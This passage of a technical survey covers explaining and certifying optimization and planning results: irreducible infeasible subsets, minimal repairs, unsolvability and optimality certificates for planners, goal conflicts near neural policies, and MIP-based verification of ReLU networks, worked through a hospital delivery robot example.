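| Collection demand | Hours limit, delivery demand | Yes | Put back |

The filter returns the hours conflict. If it had tested the hours limit first, it would have returned the battery conflict. The order of the constraints in a file can therefore determine which shortage the hospital learns about.

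For an LP, the filter usually takes a small fraction of the time the solver needed to detect the infeasibility, because each test differs little from the one before. For a MIP, every test may require a full branch-and-bound search. Chinneck suggests keeping a constraint whose test runs out of time and labelling it dubious, so the result may not be irreducible. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a similar compromise in the IIS finder added to the open-source solver SCIP. Users can ask for a conflict that may contain unnecessary members, which can be faster to find.

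The elastic filter lets constraints stretch instead of dropping them. It adds a nonnegative amount of slack to each constraint and minimizes the total. Any constraint that stretches then becomes rigid, and the filter solves the problem again:

1. The cheapest solution is two deliveries and three collections, which stretches the delivery demand by 1.
2. With the delivery demand rigid, the cheapest solution is three deliveries and one and a half collections, which stretches the collection demand by 1.5.
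3. With both demands rigid, the battery limit stretches by 3 and the hours limit by 1.
4. With all four constraints rigid, no solution exists and the filter stops.

The result contains both conflicts, so it is not an IIS, and a deletion filter must reduce it to a single IIS. But each round that stretches anything stretches at least one member of every IIS, so there can be no more such rounds than the smallest IIS has members. Chinneck therefore recommends the elastic filter for finding small conflicts.

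### Why one conflict can mislead

If the hospital sees only the battery conflict, it may buy a battery with 15 units. The report of that conflict was correct, but the request would still be impossible with the new battery because it would take nine hours.

The hospital could find and repair one conflict after another until a plan exists, but this may cost more than necessary. After buying the battery, the hospital would discover the hours conflict and might extend the shift, although asking for one fewer delivery would have solved both problems.

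A minimal repair is a set of constraints, none of which is unnecessary, whose removal makes the problem feasible. The robot has three minimal repairs: drop the delivery demand, drop the collection demand, or drop both the battery and hours limits. Every repair must remove at least one member of every conflict, because any conflict left whole would keep the problem infeasible. A repair is therefore a hitting set of the conflicts.

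The relation also works in reverse. A set that shares a member with every minimal repair is infeasible, and the IISs are the sets of this kind that lose the property if any member is removed. For the robot, an IIS must contain the delivery demand, the collection demand and one of the two limits, which gives exactly the two conflicts. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, use this relation to search for the conflict with the lowest total weight, so a user can favour some constraints over others by setting their weights. Similar conflicts arise between the goals of a sequential task.

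Few people want to remove a constraint altogether. The wards could accept one fewer delivery or two fewer collections, or the hospital could provide three more battery units and one more hour. Li and colleagues criticize methods that repeatedly remove members of an IIS, because they produce a single suggestion and often neglect the original objective. Their vehicle routing system treats total constraint violation as a second objective alongside route cost. It returns a range of compromises, each with a suggested change to the requirements.

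### Why the smallest conflict is hard to find

A deletion filter guarantees that no member of its result is superfluous, but a much smaller conflict may exist elsewhere. To prove that none does, an auditor can use plans that break the rules. Every conflict must contain at least one constraint that a given plan violates, or else the plan would satisfy the whole conflict. Three plans settle the matter for the robot:

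- Two deliveries and three collections violate only the delivery demand.
- Three deliveries and one collection violate only the collection demand.
- Three deliveries and three collections violate only the battery and hours limits.

So every conflict contains both demands and at least one limit, and none can have fewer than three members.

In *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti (2026) turns this argument into an algorithm. The algorithm collects plans and finds the smallest set of constraints such that each collected plan violates at least one of them. If some other plan satisfies the whole set, the algorithm adds that plan to the collection and repeats the search. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of every conflict, and if the set is itself infeasible, it is a smallest conflict.

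Finding a smallest IIS is NP-hard even for LPs, and the number of IISs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. An LP solver can quickly find a corner of the region of proofs that minimizes a linear function, but a smallest IIS is a corner with the fewest nonzero multipliers, and that count is not linear. Finding a smallest repair is also NP-hard.

### Turning a question into constraints

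The same method can explain why a solver rejected an alternative to a plan that does exist. Suppose a nurse asks why the robot's best plan, worth 22, doesn't include four deliveries. The auditor adds two constraints, x ≥ 4 and 5x + 4y ≥ 22, so any solution would be a plan with four deliveries that is at least as good. There is none, and the IIS consists of the two added constraints and the battery limit. Multiplying the battery limit by 2 and the others by 1 gives:

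(6x + 4y) − x − (5x + 4y) ≤ 24 − 4 − 22, or 0 ≤ −2.

Four deliveries use the whole battery charge and leave none for collections, so the plan can be worth at most 20. The hours limit has a multiplier of zero and does not appear in the IIS, so the nurse also learns that a longer shift would not help. Comparing 20 with 22 would not have shown this.

If a delivery were worth 6, four deliveries would tie with the best plan, so the added constraints would have a solution and no IIS would exist.

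*Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach into a general method called X-MILP. It translates a question into constraints that require something missing from the plan or forbid something in it. To explain why job A finishes at noon rather than job B, it forbids A from finishing at noon and requires B to finish then. Another constraint requires the alternative to be at least as good as the optimum, and a solver then finds an IIS.

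The translation can change the question. If someone asks why three jobs all finish at noon, Lera-Leri and colleagues' table of questions requires an alternative in which at most two do, but their text requires one in which none do. Moving only one job would satisfy the table's requirement but not the text's.

An impossible plan can also look merely worse, depending on which IIS the solver returns. For example, the battery limit rules out four deliveries and one collection, whatever the plan's value. But if the nurse asks for this plan, the solver may instead return the earlier conflict between the requirement of four deliveries, the battery limit and the value of 22. The auditor should first test the question without the value constraint to tell these cases apart.

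### The graph of reasons

X-MILP presents the IIS as a graph, using sentence templates that an expert writes for each type of constraint. A line joins any two constraints that share a variable. The graph is always connected. If it split into two parts with no shared variables, each part would be feasible, because removing any constraints from an IIS makes the rest feasible. Combining their solutions would then satisfy the whole IIS, which is impossible because an IIS is infeasible.

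For the nurse's question, the graph is a triangle, because the three constraints share variables. It becomes more useful when the reasons form a chain. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, where a language model turns the graph into prose, plan a six-semester degree that starts in autumn. A student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. The IIS contains the student's request and eight rules:

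- The student can take Programming Fundamentals only once.
- It must come before Programming Techniques.
- It must also come before Object Oriented Programming.
- Programming Techniques is not available in autumn.
- Object Oriented Programming is not available in autumn either.
- At least one of these two subjects must come before Operating Systems Programming.
- Operating Systems Programming is not available in spring.
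- Operating Systems Programming is compulsory.

Starting in semester 4 delays the middle subjects until semester 6, the last spring, so no autumn is left for Operating Systems Programming. This chain would be harder to see in a list of nine constraints.

In the 2025 tests, Lera-Leri and colleagues asked eight types of question about two kinds of problem. The 1,440 project-scheduling problems had 30, 60 or 90 activities. For these, the median time to find an IIS was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem, and more than three quarters of the IISs took less than a minute. The 240 auction problems, which ask which bids to accept to earn the most revenue, had 20 to 1,000 bids. Finding an IIS took no more than 0.02 seconds on average for the smallest of these, but 550 seconds for one family with 100 or 200 bids. That was about 20 times as long as solving the original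 problems, so a quickly computed plan does not guarantee a fast answer.

The IISs from the commercial solver CPLEX were the same size as the smallest possible ones in about 70% of cases, and were larger by more than two constraints in only 7%. Finding the smallest IIS took 40,000 times as long on average. These tests measured time and size, not whether people understood the graphs.

### When the plan was not optimal

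X-MILP assumes that the plan in question is optimal. A learned planner's plan may not be, so the auditor has to use that plan's value in the added constraint. The robot's proposal of three deliveries and one collection is worth 19. If the nurse asks why it doesn't include four deliveries, the auditor requires x ≥ 4 and a value of at least 19. This time the solver finds a solution with four deliveries and no collections, worth 20. The auditor can tell the nurse that there is no good reason, because this plan is better than the robot's.

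If the auditor had required a value of 22, the solver would have returned the same battery conflict as before. This conflict would not justify the planner's choice, because the proposal itself is worth less than 22 and would fail the same test.

Even with the right value, correct answers to selected questions can make a poor plan look good. If the nurse asks why the robot doesn't make four collections, the requirement y ≥ 4 conflicts with the hours limit and a value of at least 19, because a plan with at least four collections within the hours limit is worth at most 16. This is a sound reason to prefer the proposal to four collections, but it is not evidence that the proposal is the best plan. The auditor should therefore first ask whether any plan worth at least 20 exists, without specifying an alternative. Because whole errands have whole-number values, any plan that improves on 19 must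 be worth at least 20.

The solver must also be free to change the rest of the plan. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) study plans made by several cooperating agents and answer questions by changing only the decisions the user asks about. They count an explanation as valid only if the original plan scores at least as well as the alternative, so a poor plan may have no valid explanation. They prove that a valid explanation always exists if the question concerns at most k decisions and no change to k or fewer decisions would improve the plan.

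The robot's proposal meets this condition for k = 1. With one collection, the battery allows at most three deliveries, and with three deliveries, it allows at most one collection. So every question about changing only one number would have a valid explanation, even though the plan falls 3 short of the optimum. To find a better plan, the auditor has to let both numbers change.

### Is a minimal conflict a good explanation?

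Rachmut and colleagues found in a user study that people tend to prefer short explanations, which is a reason to look for small conflicts. But Harvey Greenberg distinguished finding a conflict from explaining it in *How to Analyze the Results of Linear Programs* (1993). In his terms, an isolation is a part of the model that probably contains the cause, and a diagnosis also explains that part, which can take complex reasoning.

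An IIS depends on how the rules are written. Suppose six wards each place one order, three for deliveries and three for collections, and each order is a separate constraint on a yes-or-no decision. The battery can't supply all three deliveries plus any two collections, which together need 13 units. This formulation produces three battery conflicts, each leaving out a different ward that wanted a collection. If the solver reports only one conflict, two of these wards appear to be part of the problem and the third does not, although all three placed the same kind of order.

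Splitting rules can also make a simple conflict look complicated. Chinneck describes a network-flow problem whose IIS contained 22 balance equations and 5 bounds. Adding the equations cancelled most of the variables and left a single equation that required four flows to total at least 60,342, but their upper limits added up to only 53,886. This sum explained the conflict much better than the 22 separate equations did, even though all of them were necessary to the IIS.

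The size of a conflict also depends on which rules the solver may remove. Fischetti gives an example in which two linear constraints conflict if the ranges and whole-number requirements of all 201 variables stay in force. Counting those requirements brings the total to 203. If the solver may drop them too, the smallest conflict has 9 members. The two-member version doesn't identify which variables' requirements contribute to the conflict.

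Numerical precision can produce a misleading conflict too. In another of Fischetti's examples, one whole number must equal 0.9 times a second plus a third. The values 57, 60 and 3 satisfy this rule, since 0.9 × 60 + 3 = 57. But computers store 0.9 as a binary fraction that is slightly off, so in exact arithmetic no permitted whole numbers satisfy the stored equation. The smallest exact conflict is therefore this equation and the requirements on its three variables, which is an artefact of how the computer stores 0.9. If the solver ignores errors below a billionth, the smallest conflict has 23 members.

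Rounding can also hide a solution. Two solvers accepted a set of 118 constraints as infeasible, and it was infeasible with the decimals written in the file. But Fischetti found an exact solution, with values as large as 10²⁴, for the rounded numbers that the computer stored. Although nobody could carry out such a plan, an auditor who needs a certificate should still check the proof in exact arithmetic and state which version of the data the proof covers.

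Some conflicts are too large to read. Fischetti compared the sizes of the conflicts that solvers found, after a deletion filter, with bounds on the smallest possible size. The table gives some results for the commercial solver Gurobi. Its second column counts the removable constraints, bounds and whole-number requirements, excluding redundant ones.

| Test problem | Removable elements | Conflict found by Gurobi and filter | Smallest conflict |
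|---|---|---|---|
| p0201inf | 335 | 9 | 9 |
| g503inf | 89 | 52 | 30 |
| neos-942886 | 839 | 72 | 33 |
| jnh10 | 950 | 253 | 59 to 67 |
| mod008inf | 326 | 324 | 323 |

For jnh10, a better search would leave the reader almost 200 fewer constraints to read. Lera-Leri and colleagues found only small reductions, but they used different problems and allowed only the linear constraints to be dropped.

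Conflicts in practical problems can be much shorter. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024), conflicts between staffing rules had about 10 members on average and took around a second to find. But no search can find a shorter conflict for mod008inf, because removing almost any part of the model would make the rest feasible. An auditor who wants a readable explanation of that model has to combine or rewrite its constraints, as Chinneck did with the 22 balance equations.

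## Proofs and goal conflicts in discrete planning

The impossible requests so far all needed more of something than was available, such as battery units or hours. A request can also be impossible because of the order in which things must happen. If the robot needs an access card to enter the laboratory and the card is inside, the robot cannot get in even with plenty of charge and time.

### Facts, actions and order

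Classical planning studies problems of this kind. A task has a set of facts, a starting state that sets each fact to true or false, and goals, which are facts that must be true at the end. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before it, and effects that make some facts true and others false.

Suppose the robot is outside the laboratory, has to get inside, and has two actions:

- Fetching the card from the front desk costs 2. The robot must be outside, and afterwards it has the card.
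- Entering the laboratory costs 1. The robot must be outside and have the card, which it keeps.

The cheapest plan is to fetch the card and enter, at a cost of 3.

A simple linear program (LP) for this task counts how often each action occurs and requires the total effect of the actions to turn the starting state into a goal state. The robot has to enter once, but entering doesn't change who has the card, so the totals balance even if the robot never fetches it. The LP's minimum cost is therefore 1, and its dual prices can't prove a higher bound. This bound is 2 too low because the LP ignores the precondition that the robot must have the card to enter. Requiring whole-number counts would not raise it, so the shortfall is not an integrality gap.

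Another LP, like the one for decision processes, has a variable for every state and gives the right answer of 3. However, a task with 100 facts can have more than 10³⁰ states, far too many to write down, so a practical proof has to cover enormous numbers of states with a short description.

### Proving that no plan exists

Suppose someone has left the card in the laboratory, so the robot can fetch it only from inside. The robot starts outside without the card, and every action it can take from such a state leaves it outside without the card. None of these states satisfies the goal, so no plan exists.

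Eriksson (2019) describes inductive certificates, which are based on this idea. A certificate gives a set of states, and a checker confirms that the set contains the start state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of it. The set can be huge and still have a short description. If the task also had 20 facts about other parts of the hospital, "outside without the card" would cover over a million states, but the proof would hardly change.

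Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, added certificates of unsolvability to a planner and built an independent checker. They found the overhead of producing certificates tolerable and checking them feasible in practice. Their later *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (2018) builds a proof in small steps. Each step shows that certain states can't be part of any solution, until this is shown for the starting state or for every goal state. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certification to tasks in which actions have durations.

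The checker may have bugs too. *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, a 2020 tutorial by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, points out that a checker is often much simpler than a planner, so a theorem prover can verify it.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that such proofs verify that a problem is unsolvable without making it easier to understand why, although in the card example the set of states is itself a good explanation.

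### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

To prove that a plan is optimal, the certificate also has to keep track of cost. For the original task, with the card at the front desk, this table is enough:

| Situation | Least the robot can have spent |
|---|---|
| Outside without the card | 0 |
| Outside with the card | 2 |
| Inside | 3 |

A checker has to establish three things. First, the table is correct at the start, when the accumulated cost is 0. Second, no action can make it wrong, because fetching the card brings the cost to at least 2, and entering raises it from at least 2 to at least 3. Third, every goal state has a minimum of 3 in the table. So no plan costs less than 3.

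*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a general certificate. The certificate uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over yes-or-no variables, to describe the permitted combinations of state and cost. Three formal proofs then cover the start, the actions and the goal.

The proof rules include adding multiples of constraints, as in a Farkas proof. Another rule divides a constraint by a whole number and rounds up. For example, it turns 2a + 2b ≥ 1 into a + b ≥ 1. This is valid when a and b must be 0 or 1, but an LP would also allow a = b = ¼, so adding multiples alone could not prove that a + b ≥ 1.

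The planner writes most of the proof as it searches. Dold and colleagues show this for A*, the most common search method for optimal planning. A* explores states in order of the cost of reaching them plus a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The heuristic must be admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. For each state it explores, A* logs a proof that every action leads to a state the certificate covers. For the states it never explores, the heuristic has to supply a proof that they can't lead to a cheaper plan. Because A* doesn't know the optimal cost until it finishes, the planner leaves placeholders in the log and fills them in at the end.

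The checker receives the task, the certificate and the plan's cost, which a separate validator has confirmed. It checks that the constraints encode the task correctly and then checks the three proofs. It doesn't have to repeat the search or rely on the heuristic being correct.

Dold and colleagues assess their method against five criteria from earlier work by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023):

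| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Soundness | If the checker accepts a certificate, the plan is optimal. |
| Completeness | Every optimal plan has a certificate. |
| Efficient generation | A planner can produce certificates with at most polynomial overhead. |
| Efficient verification | The checking time is polynomial in the size of the task and certificate. |
| Generality | Many kinds of planning algorithm can produce certificates efficiently. |

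The earlier work met the first two criteria but fell short on the rest. One of its methods made the task exponentially larger. The other did not suit pattern databases, which are heuristics that solve a simplified task with fewer facts ahead of time and then look up the remaining cost. Dold and colleagues cover pattern databases and one other heuristic, but they only conjecture that their approach is general.

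They calculate that logging slows A* with these heuristics by at most a constant factor. This bound comes from analysis rather than measurement, and a constant factor can still be large. Some encouraging evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) notes that the main track of the annual competition for SAT solvers, which solve logical formulas, has required proofs for about a decade. It also cites a verified toolchain for pseudo-Boolean optimization whose developers describe its overhead as close to that of SAT solving.

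### Certifying a learned planner's plan

For a learned planner, the network produces the plan, and a certifying search on the same task provides the lower bound. If the network's plan fetches the card twice before entering, it costs 5. The certificate above proves that no plan costs less than 3, so the network's plan is at most 2 above the optimal cost.

The obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires. Even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking a certificate takes time polynomial in its length, but the certificate can be exponentially longer than the task. As with dual prices, running the search for every audit gives up the learned planner's speed.

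A* could also stop early, which would give the auditor a looser bound for less computation. At any point, the lowest total of cost and estimate among the states generated but not yet expanded is a valid lower bound, and the same three-part proof would work for it.

A better heuristic also shortens the search, and machine learning can help find one as long as the result is admissible. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model working alone writes a heuristic as a program and a proof in Lean that it never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. One condition is that the estimates satisfy the Bellman inequality for costs. The proof may rely on assumptions about the task, so a separate program tests them on every training task. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) learns lower bounds by dividing each action's cost among several simplified tasks, so that their minimum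 costs can be added without overestimating.

The certificate covers only the task that the search received. People often write tasks as general rules in a compact language, which software then expands into individual facts and actions. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* that proof logging has largely not covered this expansion, leaving a "trust gap" between the user's specification and the solver's input. They close this gap for a fragment of first-order logic by making the expansion produce a checkable proof too.

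### Conflicts from a Petri-net relaxation

The simple LP that counts actions gave a poor bound on the cost of entering the laboratory, but such programs are quick to solve and can still prove that some goals are impossible. Le, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Petri Net Relaxation for Infeasibility Explanation and Sequential Task Planning*, use one for this purpose. A Petri net represents a system as tokens that move between places when transitions fire. Here each place stands for a fact or a numerical quantity, and each transition stands for an action. The LP requires that, for every place:

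tokens at the end = tokens at the start + total change from all actions

Le and colleagues add slack for actions that make a fact true when it already is, since these actions change nothing. Every real plan satisfies the resulting equations, so if no solution to them meets the goals, no plan exists.

To explain the failure, the method searches for minimal sets of goals that make the LP infeasible. Suppose one ward's goal is to have the robot inside the laboratory at the end of the day, and another's is to have it outside. The robot starts outside, so the outside place holds one token and the inside place holds none. Entering the laboratory moves the token inside. Adding the equations for the two places shows that together they can never hold more than one token. The goals require two, so the method reports that they conflict.

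The relaxation can miss a conflict because it ignores the order of actions. If the card is locked inside the laboratory, the LP still accepts a single entry, because entering leaves the card's token where it was. If the goals were to be both inside and outside, the LP would again report that they conflict, even though being inside is impossible on its own. The hospital would still have no plan if it dropped the goal of being outside. The conflicts that the LP reports are real, but they may include more goals than necessary.

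In tests on 50 unsolvable tasks of five kinds, the method detected 48 within ten minutes each, and the best of the other planners detected 34. That planner did slightly better on delivery problems, detecting nine out of ten while the method detected eight. Le and colleagues warn that floating-point errors can produce a false result, as they can with other infeasibility proofs.

### The fewest facts to remove

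Finding a conflict between goals doesn't help much when a single goal is impossible. In *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems* (2025), Welt, Lodemann and colleagues look for the smallest set of facts whose removal makes the task solvable. Removing a fact deletes it from the starting state and from every action's preconditions and effects. The method cannot remove facts that appear in the goals, since deleting the goals would make any task trivial.

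When the card is locked inside, the answer is the fact that the robot has the card. Without that fact, the robot only has to be outside to enter. This points to the cause, but the hospital can't carry it out as a repair because the real door still needs a card.

Welt and colleagues use hitting sets instead of trying every single fact, then every pair, and so on. If removing a set of facts leaves the task unsolvable, the algorithm adds facts to that set for as long as the task stays unsolvable. Any successful correction must then include at least one fact outside the enlarged set. The algorithm collects these requirements, finds the smallest set of facts that meets them all and tests it with a planner.

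On modified competition problems, this method solved 329 of the 388 tasks reported by domain, while trying every subset solved 50. Trying every subset was sometimes faster for very small corrections, but within the time limit it found no correction of more than about 12 facts. Welt and colleagues note that the test problems don't necessarily reflect the mistakes people make when writing planning tasks.

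### Goal conflicts near a neural policy

Oversubscription planning deals with tasks that have more goals than the budget allows. A plan must achieve all hard goals within a cost limit but may leave out soft goals. A minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS) is a set of soft goals that no such plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable together. It resembles an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) in which only the soft goals can be dropped.

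MUGS help answer contrastive questions. If a user asks why a plan leaves out a goal, the system finds the conflicts between that goal and the ones the plan achieves. It can then explain that adding the goal would mean giving up certain others. However, finding every MUGS takes an exhaustive search, which is feasible only for fairly small tasks.

*Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, 2024) narrows the search to plans close to what a neural policy would do. It uses Action Schema Networks, whose structure follows the definitions of a domain's actions, so a network trained once can handle different tasks in that domain. In each state, the network gives every available action a probability, and by default the policy takes the most probable one.

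A plan's distance from the policy is measured in two ways. One counts the steps at which the plan departs from the policy's first choice. The other takes the largest gap at any step between the probability the policy gives its first choice and the probability it gives the plan's action. If the plan picks an action with probability 0.4 when the best has 0.5, its distance is at least 0.1. The user sets a radius, and the search discards any plan beyond it. When the user asks why a plan leaves out a goal, the answer is then that adding it would mean either giving up another goal or going beyond the radius.

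The worked example has four soft goals. The possible plans achieve goals 1 and 2, goals 1 and 3, goals 2 and 3, or goals 3 and 4. The policy achieves goals 2 and 3.

| Plans searched | Goals achieved by these plans | Conflicts reported | Achievable subsets (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own plan | {2, 3} | {1}, {4} | 4 |
| Probability shortfall up to 0.1 | {2, 3}, {1, 2} | {1, 3}, {4} | 6 |
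| At most one departure | {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {3, 4} | {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} | 8 |
| All plans | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} | 9 |

At radius zero, the search reports that goal 1 is impossible, but only because the policy doesn't achieve it. With at most one departure, it reports a conflict between goals 1 and 2, though a plan with two departures achieves both.

These errors can lead to bad advice. Suppose a user asks why the policy's plan leaves out goal 1. The answer is that including it would require dropping goal 2 if one departure is allowed, or goal 3 if a probability shortfall of up to 0.1 is allowed. In the full task, the user can choose which of the two to drop.

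At any radius, the search can report false conflicts but cannot miss a real one, because it considers only a subset of the possible plans. If a nearby plan achieves a set of goals, the set is achievable. A set that no plan achieves will also look impossible in the smaller search, so every real conflict contains at least one reported conflict. Increasing the radius can remove false conflicts.

A reported conflict is not always part of a real one. Eifler and colleagues state that it is, which is true in their example, but a task with one easy goal and one impossible goal is a counterexample if the policy achieves neither. At radius zero, the search reports each goal as a conflict by itself, yet the easy goal is not part of any real conflict. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a reported conflict as part of a real one without searching further.

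The experiments covered 12 domains, including one based on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus. The cost limits were 50% or 75% of the cost of the best known plan for achieving all the goals. The researchers had trained the networks without cost limits. The overlap between test and training tasks ranged from none in three domains to 84% in one.

Searching near the policy helped find plans quickly. Within two minutes, it solved 8% more tasks on average than a standard planner when the radius limited probability, and 15% more when the radius limited departures from the policy. The standard planner did better in the elevator domain, however. Searching near the policy also usually did better than following the policy exactly.

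The time limit for conflicts was 30 minutes. In every domain, the search with up to three departures finished on at least as many tasks as the exact method. The effect of the probability radius depended more on the network's confidence. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, the network almost always gave its first choice a probability above 0.9, so even a large radius allowed no alternatives.

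Eifler and colleagues measured accuracy as the fraction of goal subsets that the search found to be achievable, as in the last column of the table. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary exhaustive search stopped at the same time limit. On tasks small enough to solve exactly, the ordinary search approached the right answer faster in 9 of the 12 domains. The policy was still informative, because the search that limited departures from it reached the same accuracy after exploring fewer states in every domain.

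The advantage was clearer on larger tasks. With the 75% cost limit, at least one policy-guided search beat the ordinary search in seven of the eight domains that allowed a comparison. In four of them, limiting departures more than doubled the fraction of subsets found to be achievable. With the 50% limit, the searches differed little. Nobody could compute the exact conflicts for these tasks, so the results show which search found more achievable goals but not how many false conflicts remained.

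The method uses the policy to explain the task, and Eifler and colleagues leave explaining the policy to future work. They suggest that the conflicts could describe the trade-off between achieving more goals and staying close to a policy the user trusts. An auditor can already use part of this idea. In the example, a single departure from the policy is enough to reach goals 1 and 3, so the task doesn't force the policy to miss goal 1. The method doesn't explain why the network prefers goals 2 and 3.

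The 2026 Petri-net relaxation errs in the opposite direction, so the two methods could work together. A set of goals is possible if a plan near the policy achieves it and impossible if the relaxation rules it out, so an exact search would be needed only for the sets that neither method settles. Neither group has tested this combination.

### Conflicts when outcomes are uncertain

When actions have random outcomes, a policy may achieve a goal only some of the time, so each requirement needs a threshold. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis of goal conflicts to stochastic shortest-path problems, which ask for a policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. A user can require a condition to hold with at least a certain probability, or an expected cost to stay below a limit. The system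 finds minimal sets of requirements that no policy can meet together.

In their example, an aircraft has to reach an airport, and each move has a one-in-five chance of drifting to the left. Among policies that are certain to arrive, the highest probability of avoiding a thunderstorm is about 0.78, but the policy that achieves this avoids heavy traffic with a probability of only 0.168. Another policy raises the probability of avoiding traffic to 0.36 but lowers the probability of avoiding the storm to 0.752. If the expected flight time must not exceed 5 steps, no policy can avoid the storm with a probability above 0.752.

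These conflicts are harder to find than those in classical planning. If the policy may choose its actions at random, an LP over expected visits can test whether a set of requirements is achievable, although it needs variables for every state. Steinmetz and colleagues want policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so they add yes-or-no variables, which turns the LP into a mixed-integer program (MIP). They prove that with two or more requirements the problem is NEXP-complete, which makes it harder than finding an optimal policy if, as most researchers believe, the two problems' complexity classes are different.

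The results cover all possible policies, not just one trained network. If a learned policy avoids the storm with probability 0.6, the results can show that 0.78 was achievable. If someone requires 0.9, the results show that no policy can achieve it, so retraining the network won't help.

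## Writing the neural network itself as constraints

In the search for goal conflicts near a neural policy, the constraints described the task, and the network's outputs only guided where to look. An auditor can also write the network itself as constraints, because a trained network is a fixed calculation. A solver can then analyze what the network would do over a whole range of inputs, including situations that have not arisen yet. The worst-case searches over power-grid proxies depended on this step.

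### One on-off variable per neuron

The weighted sums in each layer are linear, so they become equations as they stand. The nonlinear step takes more work. In many networks it is the rectified linear unit (ReLU): a neuron with weighted sum s outputs z = max(0, s). Suppose s can range from a lower bound L, below zero, to an upper bound U, above zero. Four inequalities and a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, describe the neuron exactly:

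z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ Uδ, z ≤ s − L(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the neuron is on, and the second and fourth inequalities force z to equal s. If δ is 0, the neuron is off, and the first and third force z to be 0. The network becomes a mixed-integer program (MIP) with one on-off variable per neuron. A neuron needs no such variable if its sum cannot change sign within the permitted inputs, so tighter bounds L and U make the program easier to solve.

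To verify a property, the auditor adds constraints that limit the inputs and state the opposite of the property, then runs the solver. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. The sensor readings may vary around that situation within the range of the noise, and the solver looks for readings that give "forward" the highest score. If it finds some, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on them. If none exist, the property holds for every reading in the range, which testing alone could not establish.

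A declared model can go into the same program. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which one part of a network predicts a power grid's operating plan and a second part calculates how much that plan violates the grid's constraints. The verifier must determine whether any demand close to a known case pushes the violation above a tolerance.

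Such questions can take a very long time to answer. Answering them is NP-complete even for simple properties and networks with only ReLU neurons. The standard test networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has only 300 neurons, but those neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns.

### The triangle relaxation

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the MIP becomes a linear program (LP), which is much easier to solve. Eliminating δ leaves three inequalities for each neuron:

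z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ U(s − L)/(U − L)

On a graph of z against s, these enclose a triangle. The neuron's true behaviour follows the two lower sides, and the relaxation also allows everything between them and the upper side.

Suppose two neurons receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the network outputs the first neuron's value minus the second's, z₁ − z₂. The true output is always 0. In the relaxation, each neuron must satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z ≤ (x + 1)/2. When x is 0, each neuron can take any value from 0 to 0.5, so z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0 are allowed, which gives an output of 0.5. This is the maximum, because averaging the two lower bounds on z₂ gives z₂ ≥ x/2, and subtracting this from the upper bound on z₁ gives z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.5.

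An auditor who wants to prove that the output stays below 0.1 gets no answer from this. The relaxed solution looks like a counterexample, but running the network with x = 0 gives an output of 0. Splitting the input range at 0 settles the question:

| Input range | Relaxed limits on each neuron | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | at least 0 and x, at most (x + 1)/2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | exactly 0 | 0 |
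| 0 to 1 | exactly x | 0 |

On each half, each neuron is either always on or always off, so its triangle shrinks to a line and the relaxation is exact. A larger network may need many splits before this happens.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The error of 0.5 arises because the relaxation treats each neuron separately and so ignores that the two neurons must agree, and better dual prices cannot remove it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put a large family of fast verifiers into one framework and showed that none of them can give a tighter bound than the best possible relaxation of each separate layer. They also proved that, for ReLU and several other common activation functions, the dual of the exact problem gives this same bound, which is 0.5 in the example.

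They then measured how much the limit matters for image classifiers. Computing the best relaxation took more than 22 years of processor time. For each image, the relaxation proved that no pixel change below a certain size could alter the classification, while an attack searched for a change that did. The smallest changes the attack found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest changes the relaxation could rule out. The best relaxation was also only slightly better than an existing one that needed less computation, so faster or more careful work on relaxations of this kind would not have closed the gap.

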